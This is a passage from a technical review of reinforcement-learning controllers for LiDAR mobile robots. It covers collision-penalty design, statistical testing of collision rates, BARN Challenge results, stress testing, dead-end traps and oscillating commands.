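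The program also rewards the steps before arrival to draw the robot more strongly toward the waypoint. The last step gets an extra r_g, the one before it r_g/2, and so on back to r_g/10. These extras add up to 2.9 r_g, so the total reward for arriving is nearly four times its nominal value, while a collision incurs the penalty r_c only once. The paper does not state r_g or r_c, so a reader cannot work out how much risk the reward encouraged the robot to take.

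Many other designs reward the robot at each step for its progress towards the goal. A robot driving in circles then gains nothing, because it loses as much reward moving away from the goal as it gains moving towards it. Rewarding the robot for being near the goal is riskier. Van Rietbergen warns that it may circle close to the goal to keep collecting reward, and advises keeping the total reward for each step at or below zero.

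Van Rietbergen also compared sets of reward terms, using DDPG. Every set rewarded progress, deducted 1 point per step, and gave 2,500 points for reaching the goal and −2,000 for a collision. The optional terms penalised sharp steering, slow driving, facing away from the goal, and coming too close to an obstacle (20 points per step).

| Optional penalties | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
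|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 65 | 0 |
| Steering, slowness, facing away | 32 | 68 | 0 |
| Steering, closeness | 22 | 19 | 59 |
| Steering, closeness, slowness | 44 | 25 | 31 |
| All four | 93 | 5 | 0 |

The figures are outcomes of 100 trials, although the last row in the thesis adds up to only 98. Without the closeness penalty, the robot crashed in about two-thirds of trials despite losing 2,000 points for each crash. This agrees with Hao's robot-arm results for a penalty on contact alone. But with only closeness and steering penalties, the robot mostly stood still. The reward also had to encourage it to keep moving and indicate which way to go.

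### The price of a collision

The sizes of the rewards set an exchange rate between time and collisions. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points, a collision costs 100, γ is 0.99, and other steps earn nothing. A shortcut ends at step 50, either at the goal or, with probability p, in a crash. A safe detour reaches the goal at step 80. Their values at the start are

shortcut: 0.99⁵⁰ × (100(1 − p) − 100p) = 60.5 × (1 − 2p)
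detour: 0.99⁸⁰ × 100 = 44.8.

The shortcut is worth more unless p exceeds about 13%. At ten commands a second, the best policy under this reward accepts up to a 13% chance of crashing to save three seconds. With a penalty of 1,000, the limit falls to about 2.4%. In general it is

p = G(1 − γᵈ)/(G + C),

where G is the goal reward, C the collision penalty and d the number of steps saved. The discount factor matters as much as the penalty:

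| Discount factor γ | Limit with C = 100 | Limit with C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 48% | 8.7% |
| 0.99 | 13% | 2.4% |
| 0.999 | 1.5% | 0.27% |

Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the limit more than making the penalty ten times larger does. But it also makes the values harder to learn, because they depend on events much further ahead. When van Rietbergen made this change with DDPG, the success rate fell from 99% to 88%, and collisions rose from 1 to 12 in 100.

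Ali and colleagues give 20 points for reaching the goal and subtract 10 for a failed run, 1 for a collision and 0.1 for each step, so a collision that doesn't end the run carries the same penalty as ten extra steps. In *DenseCAvoid* (2020), which trained a robot to drive through crowds, a collision subtracts 20 points and each intermediate waypoint adds 10, so a collision cancels the reward for two waypoints.

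Even a small collision penalty can help when the reward previously had none. *The One RING* (2024) describes an indoor navigation controller for many kinds of robot, originally trained without a collision penalty. Adding a penalty of 0.1 cut its collision rate from 7.77% to 4.03% and raised the share of collision-free runs from 46.90% to 60.57%.

### Why not make the penalty enormous?

To set the limit in the shortcut example at one crash in 10,000, a developer would need a penalty of about 260,000 at γ = 0.99. But the robot can also avoid collisions by not moving. A parked robot scores 0, so setting off has a higher average score only if the chance of crashing on the way is below G/(G + C). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 100, 9% for 1,000, and 0.04% for 260,000.

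An untrained controller crashes often. If the crash penalty is large, the critics learn that driving forward leads to a large loss, and the actor lowers its speed. The replay buffer then fills with records of a stationary robot, which don't show how to reach a goal. By this point the speed action a₁ is near −1, where tanh is almost flat, so further training changes the actor's output slowly. Large penalties also dominate the critics' training because the errors are squared. An error of 1,000 points on one crash counts as much as errors of 10 points on each of 10,000 other records, and the critics may need to correct those smaller errors to distinguish a good route from a poor one.

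Van Rietbergen saw robots stop in front of walls to avoid the collision penalty, often until time ran out, and never learn to go around them. The same effect appears in other kinds of task. In *Trajectory First* (2025), one standard training method with a greatly increased collision penalty produced robot arms that never touched the button they had to press. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) varied the penalty for simulated pedestrians and found that they reached their destinations most reliably at about −0.05, and less reliably with larger or smaller penalties. That number applies only to the study's own reward scale, but an intermediate penalty probably works best in general.

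A reward that worked in one study may not work in another. *Enhancing Robotic Navigation* (Young, Hossain and Roy, 2023) used almost the same reward terms as van Rietbergen's full set, including the 2,500 and −2,000 points. Van Rietbergen's TD3 controller succeeded in 97% of trials, but all three algorithms that Young and colleagues trained, including TD3, kept colliding with obstacles throughout 4,000 episodes. The reward is only one of several things that have to be right. Constrained training instead sets the acceptable collision risk directly, so the developer doesn't have to guess how large the penalty for a collision should be.

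### Varying the training runs

A controller that always starts in the same place and drives to the same goal can succeed by memorising a route. Cimurs and colleagues therefore picked a new start, a new goal and new positions for four boxes before each of the 800 training episodes.

Ali and colleagues, at the Politecnico di Torino and the University of Coimbra, tried to measure the effect of such variation. They trained a TD3 controller in 16 simulated arenas, each 16 by 16 metres, with a new start, heading and goal for every run. They compared it with a TD3 controller from earlier research that had trained in 300 arenas, each 4.5 by 4.5 metres, always with the same start and goal. By the end of training, their controller succeeded in 95% of runs and collided in 4%, while the earlier one succeeded in 70% and collided in 24%.

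Those percentages come from different arenas, and Ali and colleagues acknowledge that some of the small arenas were extremely narrow. A fairer comparison is their test on ten routes through a maze that neither controller had seen. The controller trained with random goals reached eight goals and the other reached three. However, Ali and colleagues count a goal as reached even after up to three collisions. If only collision-free runs are counted, the totals fall to five and two.

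Varied training probably helped, but the size and layout of the arenas changed along with the starts and goals, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Training two controllers in the same arenas, one with fixed goals and one with random goals, would measure the effect of varying the goals.

Random generation also has limits. Ali and colleagues kept every start and goal at least 1.7 metres from any obstacle, so the controller was never trained to start beside a wall or stop in front of one. In the maze, it failed on a route where a long wall blocked the way to the goal.

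### Keeping a classical planner around the network

Many developers use the network for only part of the job, as Liu and colleagues did when they combined TD3 with DWA. A separate planner can also choose where the network should steer the robot next. Cimurs and colleagues did this with a program that collects possible waypoints from the laser scans. A sudden jump between neighbouring readings suggests an opening, and a run of rays that hit nothing suggests free space. The program scores each candidate on its distance from the robot and from the final goal, and on how much of the surrounding map is known. It sends the best one to the network and deletes any that the robot fails to reach. The program in effect gives the robot a memory, which the network lacks.

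Both versions always reached the goal in the first test building, but the bare network travelled 77 metres on average, compared with 41 for the version with waypoints, because it drove into a dead end and had to follow the wall to get out. In a second, harder building with furniture and glass walls, the version with waypoints reached the goal in all five runs. The bare network never reached it unaided. It failed twice, and an operator then steered it out of the starting area in the other three runs.

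Cimurs and colleagues also kept the waypoints and replaced the network with a standard local planner. In the first building, the paths were still 40 metres long but took 124 seconds instead of 88. The robot had to wait at every waypoint while its small onboard computer planned a new path. In the second building, this version succeeded four times and once hit a chair after planning a path between the chair's legs. Five runs per version are too few to rank the two, but they show that a small network can replace the local planner without making the system worse.

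Waypoints don't always help. In *Guidance, Navigation, and Control Techniques for Service Robotics*, Ali (2026) ran the controller trained with random goals through the same maze with and without a global route from MoveBase, an older ROS navigation package. Both versions reached nine of ten goals, and the average path was 24.9 metres with MoveBase and 21.5 without. The controller had no collisions with MoveBase and four without, but all four happened on the one route where both versions failed, so the planner had little to improve on the other nine. The results also vary between tests. In the 2025 paper, the same controller had nine collisions on these ten routes while following MoveBase's global path.

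The planner can also use the network's output to drive the robot. In *Collision-Free Robot Navigation in Crowded Environments* (2024), the network proposes a few points for the robot to pass through. Model predictive control, an optimiser that repeatedly plans a short stretch of motion, then turns these points into a path the robot can follow. The reward includes a penalty for the gap between the proposed points and the optimised ones, and tests without this penalty showed that it was important for a high success rate. In *Learning Dynamic Weight Adjustment for Spatial-Temporal Trajectory Planning in Crowd Navigation* (2024), the network instead sets the weights of a classical planner. Poor weights can make the planner so aggressive or so cautious that it finds no safe path, and training runs ended early when this happened several times in a row.

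A filter that blocks collisions during training changes what the network learns. *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (2023) trained a simulated vessel behind such a filter. Since the vessel never hit anything, the collision penalty never applied. With no other penalty for danger, only 23% of episodes were free of collisions. Penalizing the network each time the filter stepped in raised this to 94%, and a penalty based directly on the LiDAR distances worked better still.

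Finally, a planner can help with training and then drop out. *Robust Path Planning via Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses an artificial potential field, a classical method that pulls the robot towards the goal and pushes it away from obstacles. For each training record, the critics rate both the actor's next command and the planner's, taking the lower of their two estimates for each, and the target uses whichever command rates higher:

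y = r + γ max( value of the actor's command, value of the planner's command ).

If the actor's command has a value of 35 and the planner's has a value of 40, the target uses 40. The critics therefore learn the value of driving with the planner available, but after training the actor drives without it. Until the actor has learned to match the planner, the critics overestimate the value of its driving alone.

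The complete system averaged a reward of 705 over ten training runs, compared with −35 for plain TD3. Adding the potential field to plain TD3 helped only slightly, while sampling low-reward records more often helped more. The paper reports no success or collision rates, and its reward is a poor substitute for them. The robot receives reward at every step for being near the goal but no bonus for arriving, so a robot that circles the goal until time runs out could score very well.

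## Testing the controller and reading the scores

Training rewards show whether learning is progressing, but not how often the robot crashes. *Robust Path Planning via Deep Reinforcement Learning* also offers the critics' average value estimate as evidence of stability, and rejects success rates as too variable. But that estimate is only a prediction and can be wrong. To judge safety, a developer has to count how many test runs end at the goal, in a collision, or at the time limit.

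### A test protocol

The controller should be tested on maps it has never driven. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained TD3 controllers for a simulated Jackal on BARN obstacle courses and set 50 courses aside for testing. Controllers trained on 50 other courses succeeded in about 80% of runs on their training courses but only 65% on the unseen ones. Success on the unseen courses was 43% after training on five courses and 74% after training on 250.

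The developer should also train the controller several times with different random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices), because a single training run may do well by luck. Xu and colleagues trained each design three times. Their TD3 controllers without memory scored 65 ± 4%, which is little variation. One design with a memory network, tested among moving walls, scored 33 ± 28%, so a single run could have given a misleadingly high or low score.

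Every planner in a comparison should drive the same list of starts and goals. The developer can then look at the routes where two planners' results differ. If one planner crashes on two routes and the other crashes on the same two plus a third, their results differ on only one route.

A test report needs separate columns for collisions and timeouts, and it has to define a collision. In the 2025 BARN finals, according to Xiao and colleagues, touching a cardboard box counted as a collision only if the box moved. The winning robot completed all five runs on the first course but brushed against boxes in two of them. Recording the smallest gap between robot and obstacle in every run would also reveal near misses.

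The comparison also needs a classical planner tuned as carefully as the learned one, without using the test maps. DWA's results depend heavily on its weights, so beating one untuned version is weak evidence that the learned planner is better.

### The TD3-DWA paper

Liu and colleagues' test of TD3-DWA is typical of published tests. They argue that because DWA considers only constant velocities, it can miss good trajectories, especially at higher speeds and over longer projections. They therefore trained a TD3 network to supply v and ω from LiDAR readings. They compared the hybrid with plain DWA, TEB and DQN-DWA, a similar hybrid that uses the older Deep Q-Network algorithm. Each planner drove 100 runs in each of two simulated arenas.

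| Planner | Collisions, 10 × 15 m | Average time and path | Collisions, 25 × 25 m | Average time and path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3-DWA | 2 | 11.6 s, 11.6 m | 0 | 22.3 s, 20.4 m |
| DQN-DWA | 3 | 14.5 s, 10.3 m | 1 | 29.5 s, 23.8 m |
| DWA | 14 | 18.4 s, 13.7 m | 8 | 26.1 s, 27.4 m |
| TEB | 11 | 21.9 s, 15.8 m | 8 | 30.4 s, 25.2 m |

The larger arena has the same number of obstacles in about four times the area, so it is probably the easier test. All four planners collided less often there.

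The results have no column for timeouts, so the robot may not have reached the goal in some of the 98 runs without a collision. A robot that never moved could also record 0 collisions in 100 runs. The paper doesn't report near misses, repeated training runs, or whether the test layouts differed from the training layouts.

How the hybrid uses the network's output is also unclear. According to one passage, the robot can use the network's v and ω directly, in place of DWA's sampled candidates. Another passage describes the network's trajectory as "auxiliary" and competitive, which suggests that DWA's scoring still chooses between it and others. If the robot uses the output directly, without a classical check, the two collisions reflect the performance of the network alone. If DWA still chooses the trajectory, it may have prevented some collisions, and the network could do worse without it.

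The DWA baseline raises doubts beyond its unstated weights. Liu and colleagues describe how plain DWA samples, projects and scores commands, but they leave out the step that discards commands that would leave the robot unable to stop in time. Taken literally, their formulas also allow only three speeds and three turning rates at each step, which gives nine candidates, compared with 800 in the planner of Jooyandeh and colleagues. If Liu and colleagues ran DWA this way, its 14 collisions are weak evidence of how a properly built version would perform.

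### What 100 runs can show

A planner that collides twice in 100 runs may have a true collision rate well above or below 2%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%. At a true rate of 7%, the planner would have two or fewer collisions in only about 1 in 40 sets of 100 runs, and at 0.2% it would have two or more about as rarely.

The interval for DQN-DWA's three collisions is 0.6% to 8.5%, which overlaps almost completely with TD3-DWA's. A planner with a true rate of 3% has two or fewer collisions in 42% of such tests. To have an 80% chance of telling a 2% rate from a 3% rate, an experimenter would need about 3,800 runs of each planner. If TD3-DWA and DWA had the same true rate, a gap as wide as the one between their 2 and 14 collisions would appear in fewer than 1% of experiments. So TD3-DWA did collide less often than this version of DWA in this arena, provided the runs were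 independent.

Zero collisions in 100 runs in the larger arena are also consistent with a substantial collision rate. If the collision probability is p, the chance of 100 clean runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% at p = 2.95%, so the result excludes only rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. For n clean runs, the limit is close to 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean runs, or about 47,000 runs if one ends in a collision. At 11.6 seconds each, 30,000 runs are about four days of continuous simulated driving, which is practical on a few computers but hard to arrange with a real robot.

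These figures assume independent runs. If a controller drives the same route ten times in a simulator with little randomness, it will probably crash every time or not at all. When m runs share a map and their outcomes have a correlation ρ, n runs carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The BARN Challenge runs each planner ten times on each of 50 courses. With ρ = 0.5, those 500 runs are worth about 91. The 30,000 runs would need to cover thousands of different layouts, and even then the result applies only to layouts like the ones the simulator generates.

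### Why published rates don't form a ranking

Recent TD3 variants have high reported scores. *Adaptive Mapless Mobile Robot Navigation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nasti, Najar and Chishti, 2025) adds a network that predicts a compressed version of what the robot will sense next, and rewards the robot for reaching situations the network predicts badly. The paper reports 93.1% success and 6.8% collisions in simulation, so almost every failure was a collision. At that rate, a robot that made 100 similar trips a day would crash about seven times a day, though the paper calls the collision rate low.

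*Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Navigation for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* (2025) introduces ACR-TD3, which adds penalties to the actor's training objective for abrupt changes in velocity, closeness to obstacles and speeds above 0.5 m/s. In three simulated arenas with four, six and eight moving obstacles, ACR-TD3 succeeded in 99%, 98% and 96.7% of runs, compared with 96%, 94% and 90.3% for plain TD3.

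Each of those figures comes from three rounds of 100 runs. The gap in the hardest arena is too large to be chance if the runs were independent. But the three rounds repeated only the test, not the training, so one lucky training run could still explain the gap. The penalties may not explain it, because two of the three cannot change the actor as the paper writes them. The closeness penalty depends on a distance the LiDAR measured before the current command, so the command cannot affect it. The speed penalty has no effect because the robot's top speed is already 0.5 m/s.

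It would be a mistake to rank ACR-TD3 first with 99%, TD3-DWA second with 98% of runs free of collisions, and the controller of Nasti and colleagues third, because plain TD3's own score varied widely between tests. It scored 96% in ACR-TD3's easiest arena, 65% on the unseen courses of Xu and colleagues and 52% in Ali's test world. Differences in arenas, robots and rewards changed the score far more than any of these new variants did.

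Run length also affects how the controllers compare. ACR-TD3 failed once in 100 runs averaging 4.3 metres in the easiest arena, or about 2.3 failures per kilometre. TD3-DWA collided twice in 100 runs averaging 11.6 metres in the smaller arena, or about 1.7 collisions per kilometre. ACR-TD3 therefore has the lower rate per run but the higher rate per kilometre. Even the comparison by distance is rough, because ACR-TD3's failures can include timeouts and its simulator counts coming within 13 cm of an obstacle as a collision.

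### Results on shared courses

Testing planners on the same courses removes most of these differences. Xu and colleagues ran TD3 and two classical planners on the same 50 unseen courses, with a limit of 80 seconds per run.

| Planner | Success rate | Average time of successful runs | Average time until failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 65% | 7.5 s | 8.0 s |
| TD3 with a collision constraint | 74% | 8.6 s | 16.2 s |
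| TEB | 70% | 26.9 s | 26.9 s |
| DWA | 82% | 35.6 s | 62.7 s |

TD3 was almost five times as fast as DWA but failed about twice as often. The last column also shows how it failed. A timeout lasts the full 80 seconds, so an average of 8 seconds means that at most a tenth of TD3's failures were timeouts, and the rest were collisions. Most of DWA's failures were probably timeouts. (The paper's text gives DWA's average as 88.6 seconds, which is longer than the time limit.)

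The BARN Challenge scores planners differently. A failed run scores 0. A successful run's score is the shortest possible time, at the full 2 m/s, divided by the actual time, up to a maximum of 0.5. On a 10-metre course the shortest time is 5 seconds, so any successful run of up to 10 seconds scores 0.5, and one of 35.6 seconds scores 0.14. With the averages in the table, TD3 would score about 0.33 and DWA about 0.12, although DWA reached the goal more often. The score is useful for choosing a fast planner, but a planner with a high collision rate can still score well.

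The BARN Challenge lists these scores, among others, for 50 courses that the teams did not see in advance:

| Planner | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IN2BOT (2026 winner) | Classical | 0.4975 |
| EW-Glab (2026) | Classical | 0.4880 |
| LiCS-KI (2024) | Imitation learning | 0.4762 |
| LiCS-KI (2025) | Reinforcement learning | 0.4611 |
| End-to-end baseline | Reinforcement learning | 0.4083 |
| APPLR-DWA baseline | DWA with learned settings | 0.3052 |
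| Elastic Band baseline | Classical | 0.2832 |
| DWA baselines, fast and default | Classical | 0.2047 and 0.1656 |

The end-to-end baseline is the closest thing here to a TD3 result, because it comes from Xu and colleagues, whose reported experiments used TD3. It scores far above the classical baselines but well below the best classical entries. A paper that compares its network only with default DWA can therefore report a large improvement even if the network scores far below the best classical systems. Since no run earns more than 0.5, the scores also imply minimum success rates. The end-to-end baseline must have succeeded in at least 82% of its runs, and IN2BOT failed in at most two of its 500.

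A speed limit can change which controller scores higher. In Wizwand's *Robot Navigation on BARN v_max*, an automatically compiled table of published results, the end-to-end baseline has 53% success and 42% collisions at a limit of 0.5 m/s, compared with 55% and 9% for DWA. At 1 m/s, the baseline has 69% success and 27% collisions, compared with 43% and 26% for DWA. Such tables can contain errors, but the pattern is plausible. The TD3 controllers of Xu and colleagues averaged about 1.3 m/s, so a limit of 0.5 m/s makes a similar controller drive more slowly than it learned to.

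The physical finals are much harder than the simulation. In June 2026, IN2BOT won with an official score of seven successes out of nine, but the rules count only the best three timed runs on each course. In the full list of runs published by Xiao and colleagues, IN2BOT and EW-Glab each succeeded in 7 of 18, although wireless interference cut EW-Glab off from its robot for most of the third course. Before the timed runs, each team had one attempt at each course without adjusting its software, and only one of those 12 attempts succeeded.

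All the finalists in 2025 and 2026 used classical methods. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the precision the courses require and to engineers' ability to inspect, debug and fine-tune classical software. The rules also favour fine-tuning, because teams have 20 to 25 minutes on each course to adjust their settings between runs. An engineer can change a clearance weight in that time but can hardly retrain and retest a network. Because no learned system reached the last two finals, they don't directly compare the two approaches. LiCS-KI, the learned system that won in 2024, qualified again in 2025 but missed the finals because a team member was ill.

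Xu and colleagues ran a small direct comparison on three real courses. A TD3 controller trained on 250 simulated courses completed all nine runs, one trained on 50 completed two, and DWA completed eight. With only nine runs, the first controller's true success rate could plausibly be as low as about 72%.

### Searching for rare failures

Random testing becomes expensive as a controller improves. At one collision in 10,000 runs, a developer needs a million runs to collect about 100 collisions to study. Importance sampling reduces this cost by generating dangerous situations more often than they really occur and correcting for it afterwards. If situation s has a real probability P(s) and the test generates it with probability q(s), each run gets a weight w = P(s)/q(s). The estimated collision rate is

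(sum of the weights of all runs that ended in a collision) / (number of runs).

Suppose a person steps out close to the robot in one run in 1,000, the robot hits them one time in ten, and it never collides otherwise. The true collision rate is then 1 in 10,000 runs. A developer who makes the person step out in half of 1,000 test runs will see about 50 collisions, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000, with a typical error of about 14%. Random testing would need roughly 500,000 runs for the same precision. But the estimate depends on how often the developer assumes people step out. If they really do so in one run in 200, the collision rate is five times as high.

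The developer must also know roughly which situations cause failures. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that the method can fail when the test distribution misses part of the failure region. If the robot hits both pedestrians and table tops, but the tests concentrate on pedestrians, the estimated failure rate will usually be too low. The paper proposes searching through a normalizing flow, a reversible network that converts simple random numbers into simulated outcomes, because separate groups of failures are easier to cover there. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds error bounds that hold for a finite number of samples, so the estimated rate has a stated confidence.

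A program can also learn which situations are dangerous. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) train a small network on the outcomes of earlier runs to score the risk of new situations. Their program chooses high-scoring situations more often but picks a fixed share ε uniformly at random, so every candidate can still be chosen. If all candidates are equally likely in reality, this also keeps every weight below 1/ε. When the program chooses a disturbance at every step, however, the weights multiply and can still become very large. A weight of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives almost 14,000, and one such run can dominate the estimate. He and colleagues used the selected situations mainly for further training, and cut failures by 59–67% on a four-legged robot and a simulated manipulation task. They didn't test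 a wheeled robot or TD3.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to fail. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, trains a second reinforcement-learning agent to control the surroundings while the system under test runs unchanged. For a mobile robot, this agent could choose each pedestrian's next step and the error in each LiDAR reading. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

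maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E,

where the actions a are the disturbances and E is the set of failures, such as collisions. A pedestrian who drifts slightly into the robot's path therefore counts for more than one who suddenly sprints at it. The search needs no access to the network's weights, so it works equally well on a TD3 controller or on DWA.

In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out that if the search finds the most likely failure, its probability is an upper limit on the probability of any other single failure. This doesn't limit the total collision rate, because thousands of less likely failures can add up. They also warn that the search can settle on a failure that is not the most likely one, and that it needs accurate models of everyone in the scene. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous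 Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that the search tends to repeat one type of failure and to produce crashes that no controller could avoid, such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary robot. Adding knowledge about driving to the search reward produced a wider range of useful failures.

Detailed simulators make each search for failures slow. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first found failures in a simpler, faster simulator and then used them as demonstrations for a search in a detailed one. This took far fewer steps in the detailed simulator than searching there from the start. For a LiDAR robot, the simpler simulator could use a flat map and ideal motion, and the detailed one could add wheel slip and sensor noise.

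Most of this work on stress testing concerns cars and aircraft, but differential stress testing, an extension that Lee also describes, fits the development of a TD3 controller well. It looks for situations where one system fails and another does not. After each retraining, a developer could use it to find routes that the old controller completed but the new one does not, even when both have the same success rate.

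## Failures of motion: dead ends, oscillation and moving obstacles

Faulty sensor readings cause some failed runs, but a controller can also fail when every reading is exact.

### Caught in a dead end

Suppose a U-shaped wall forms an alcove 2 metres wide and 12 metres deep, and the goal lies 3 metres beyond its closed end. The scanner covers the half-circle in front of the robot out to 10 metres, as in the design of Cimurs and colleagues, and the controller has no memory.

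1. At the mouth of the alcove, the scan shows a wall on each side and nothing ahead. The goal is straight ahead, so the controller drives forward. In an open corridor, this would be correct.
2. After 2 metres the end wall comes into range. The goal is still straight ahead, and the robot continues until the wall is close.
3. The controller turns the robot around and drives it back out. The closed end is now outside the scanner's view.
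4. Beyond the mouth, the scan shows open space and the goal is directly behind. The controller turns the robot back towards the goal.
5. The robot reaches the mouth again, facing the alcove.

The observation in step 5 is the same as in step 1. A network without memory is a fixed function, a = π(o), so the same observation always produces the same command. If nothing in the room has moved, the same command from the same pose also produces the same motion. The robot therefore repeats the loop until time runs out, taking about 45 seconds per lap at 0.5 m/s. The robot usually repeats the loop even if the observations at the mouth only nearly match, because similar observations mostly produce similar commands.

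A memoryless controller can escape some traps. It can get out of the alcove and around it by keeping the wall on its right. The bare network of Cimurs and colleagues escaped its dead end by following the wall, which is why it drove 77 metres instead of 41. But the observation in step 4, with open space ahead and the goal behind, also occurs in many rooms where turning back is correct, and the network can learn only one command for that observation.

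In the logs, the distance to the goal falls and rises in a regular cycle as the robot retraces its path. The robot can also get stuck swinging from side to side at the end wall, because turning left puts the goal on its right and turning right puts it on its left.

### Waypoints that lead out

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Local-Minimum Escaper*, measured how much waypoints help on 100 difficult BARN maps. One of their test planners was DRL-DCLP, the reinforcement-learning controller that did well in the earlier BARN comparison. (It is not identified as a TD3 controller.)

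| Planner | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRL-DCLP alone | 71.3% | 7.7% | 21.0% |
| DRL-DCLP with Local-Minimum Escaper | 86.0% | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| DRL-DCLP with a global planner | 88.0% | 6.3% | 5.7% |
| DWA alone | 60.7% | 25.3% | 14.0% |
| DWA with Local-Minimum Escaper | 86.0% | 13.0% | 1.0% |

The global-planner figures come from DRL-DCLP's original paper, so that row is only a rough comparison. Timeouts fell sharply, from 21.0% to 4.5%, without retraining the network. In four real rooms, DRL-DCLP got stuck every time on its own but always reached the goal with the added waypoints.

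The program uses the obstacle's shape to find a way out. It treats neighbouring scan points as one obstacle if the robot cannot fit between them, then finds the obstacle that blocks the line to the goal. It favours waypoints near whichever end of that obstacle requires the smaller detour from the goal's direction. It also keeps its previous waypoint unless a new one scores much better, so the robot doesn't keep switching between ways round the obstacle.

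This works only if the scan shows enough of the obstacle. The program stores only its last waypoint and the robot's last eight positions, which cover 1.6 seconds at five commands a second, so an alcove deeper than the scanner's range would look open again on every visit. The waypoint program of Cimurs and colleagues handles this better because it deletes waypoints that the robot has failed to reach, but it has to keep a map and track the robot's position.

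*DR. Nav* (2025) tries to keep the robot out of dead ends. It uses a camera and a LiDAR to estimate the probability that each cell of a local map leads to a dead end, and adds this to the planner's cost function. This requires a second sensor and a mapping program. A robot that is already in a dead end may need to reverse. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a car-like robot in narrow dead ends, including some that it must leave backwards. Each one has a way out, because the program first draws a path that the robot can drive and then builds walls around it. A controller that can't command reverse would fail in some of these dead ends no matter how long it trained.

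### When memory in the network helps

A recurrent network such as an LSTM (long short-term memory) carries a set of numbers from one step to the next and updates them with each observation, so it can give different commands the first and second times the robot visits a place. But in *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation*, Yang, Frivik and colleagues (2025) found that a controller with an LSTM still looped in a dead-end corridor.

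A separate test suggests why. The LSTM recalled the labels of the landmarks it had passed with 100% accuracy, but it was poor at working out where they were relative to the robot's new position. A wall that was 3 metres ahead is 3 metres behind once the robot has turned around, and a memory that doesn't make this conversion is little use for finding a way out. Yang and colleagues added a multiplication to the memory update:

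g = tanh( s ⊙ (Wx + Uh + b) ), with s = Vx + c,

where x is the current input, h the memory, g the new content for the memory, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The other letters are learned weights. Because x includes the robot's own motion, the network can learn to adjust what it remembers as the robot moves.

With this change and a refinement to how the memory keeps old content, success in mazes rose from 70.3% to 76.0%. Overall success rose from 63.5% to 78.9%, mostly because of gains on staircases, which a wheeled LiDAR robot can't climb. The study used PPO and a depth camera, so the gain for a TD3 controller with LiDAR could be different.

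Yang and colleagues also tested two simpler forms of memory. A network that received its last four camera frames succeeded in 38.2% of runs, and one with a map and about 20 metres of its past path succeeded in 60.4%. Their complete system succeeded in 78.3%. Replacing only the four frames with their new memory raised the first network's success rate to 66.3%. The controller with 20 metres of history looped in a corridor about 30 metres long because it had lost the record of its earlier visit by the time it returned.

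Memory makes training slower and more complicated. TD3's replay buffer has to supply sequences instead of single steps, and Yang and colleagues had to train two policies side by side to keep training with memory from settling on poor solutions. In *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026), recurrent versions of a drone controller took about 2.4 to 2.5 times as long to train, and the final design had no memory.

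### Oscillation and jerky commands

A robot whose commands keep jumping wears out its motors, wastes energy and can swing a corner into a wall. One cause is a steep policy, in which the command changes a great deal between neighbouring observations. Suppose the goal is at an angle θ to the left and the controller turns the robot at ω = Kθ. After one control step of length Δt, the remaining angle is

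θ(1 − KΔt).

If KΔt is above 1, the robot turns past the goal. If it is above 2, which at ten commands a second means a K above 20, each overshoot is larger than the last until ω reaches its limit. A controller that switches from full right to full left, at 1 rad/s each way, as the goal moves from 1° right to 1° left has a K of about 57. The robot turns 5.7° in one step, crosses the whole 2° band and reverses at the next step. TD3's target smoothing doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't limit how fast the command changes with the observation.

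Saturation has a similar effect. If the critic's estimate keeps rising as the turn gets harder, training pushes the input to tanh further from zero until the output is stuck near 1 or −1, where tanh is almost flat. The controller can then drive roughly straight only by alternating between hard left and hard right.

A developer can easily find both problems in a log of ω by counting how often it changes sign each second and measuring what share of commands lies within 10% of the limit. *DODGER* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that this share was 87% for one version of a humanoid's navigation controller and 5% for another. The two versions were trained with different safety rules. The first version's rule considered mainly distance and became insensitive to turning when the robot was heading straight at an obstacle. Adding a penalty on turning reduced the 87% only to 62%. The result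 shows that the training signal can cause near-constant hard turning, but both versions used PPO, so it doesn't show how often TD3's tanh causes it.

In *Optimized TD3 algorithm for robust autonomous navigation*, Neamah and Mayorga Mayorga (2024) found that a simulated robot's speed and turning rate oscillated under plain TD3. A tuned version drove more smoothly and raised the success rates in three environments from 66% to 69%, 83% to 92%, and 64% to 81%. They changed several settings at once, so it is unclear which changes helped. The reward function printed in the paper adds the turning rate, where most designs subtract it. If their code did the same, it rewarded the robot for turning, which may have caused some of the oscillation.

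### Smoothing and what it costs

One way to discourage oscillation is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the command changes. The observation then has to include the previous command, or the critics can't predict the penalty. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier studies found such penalties could increase oscillation when rewards were sparse.

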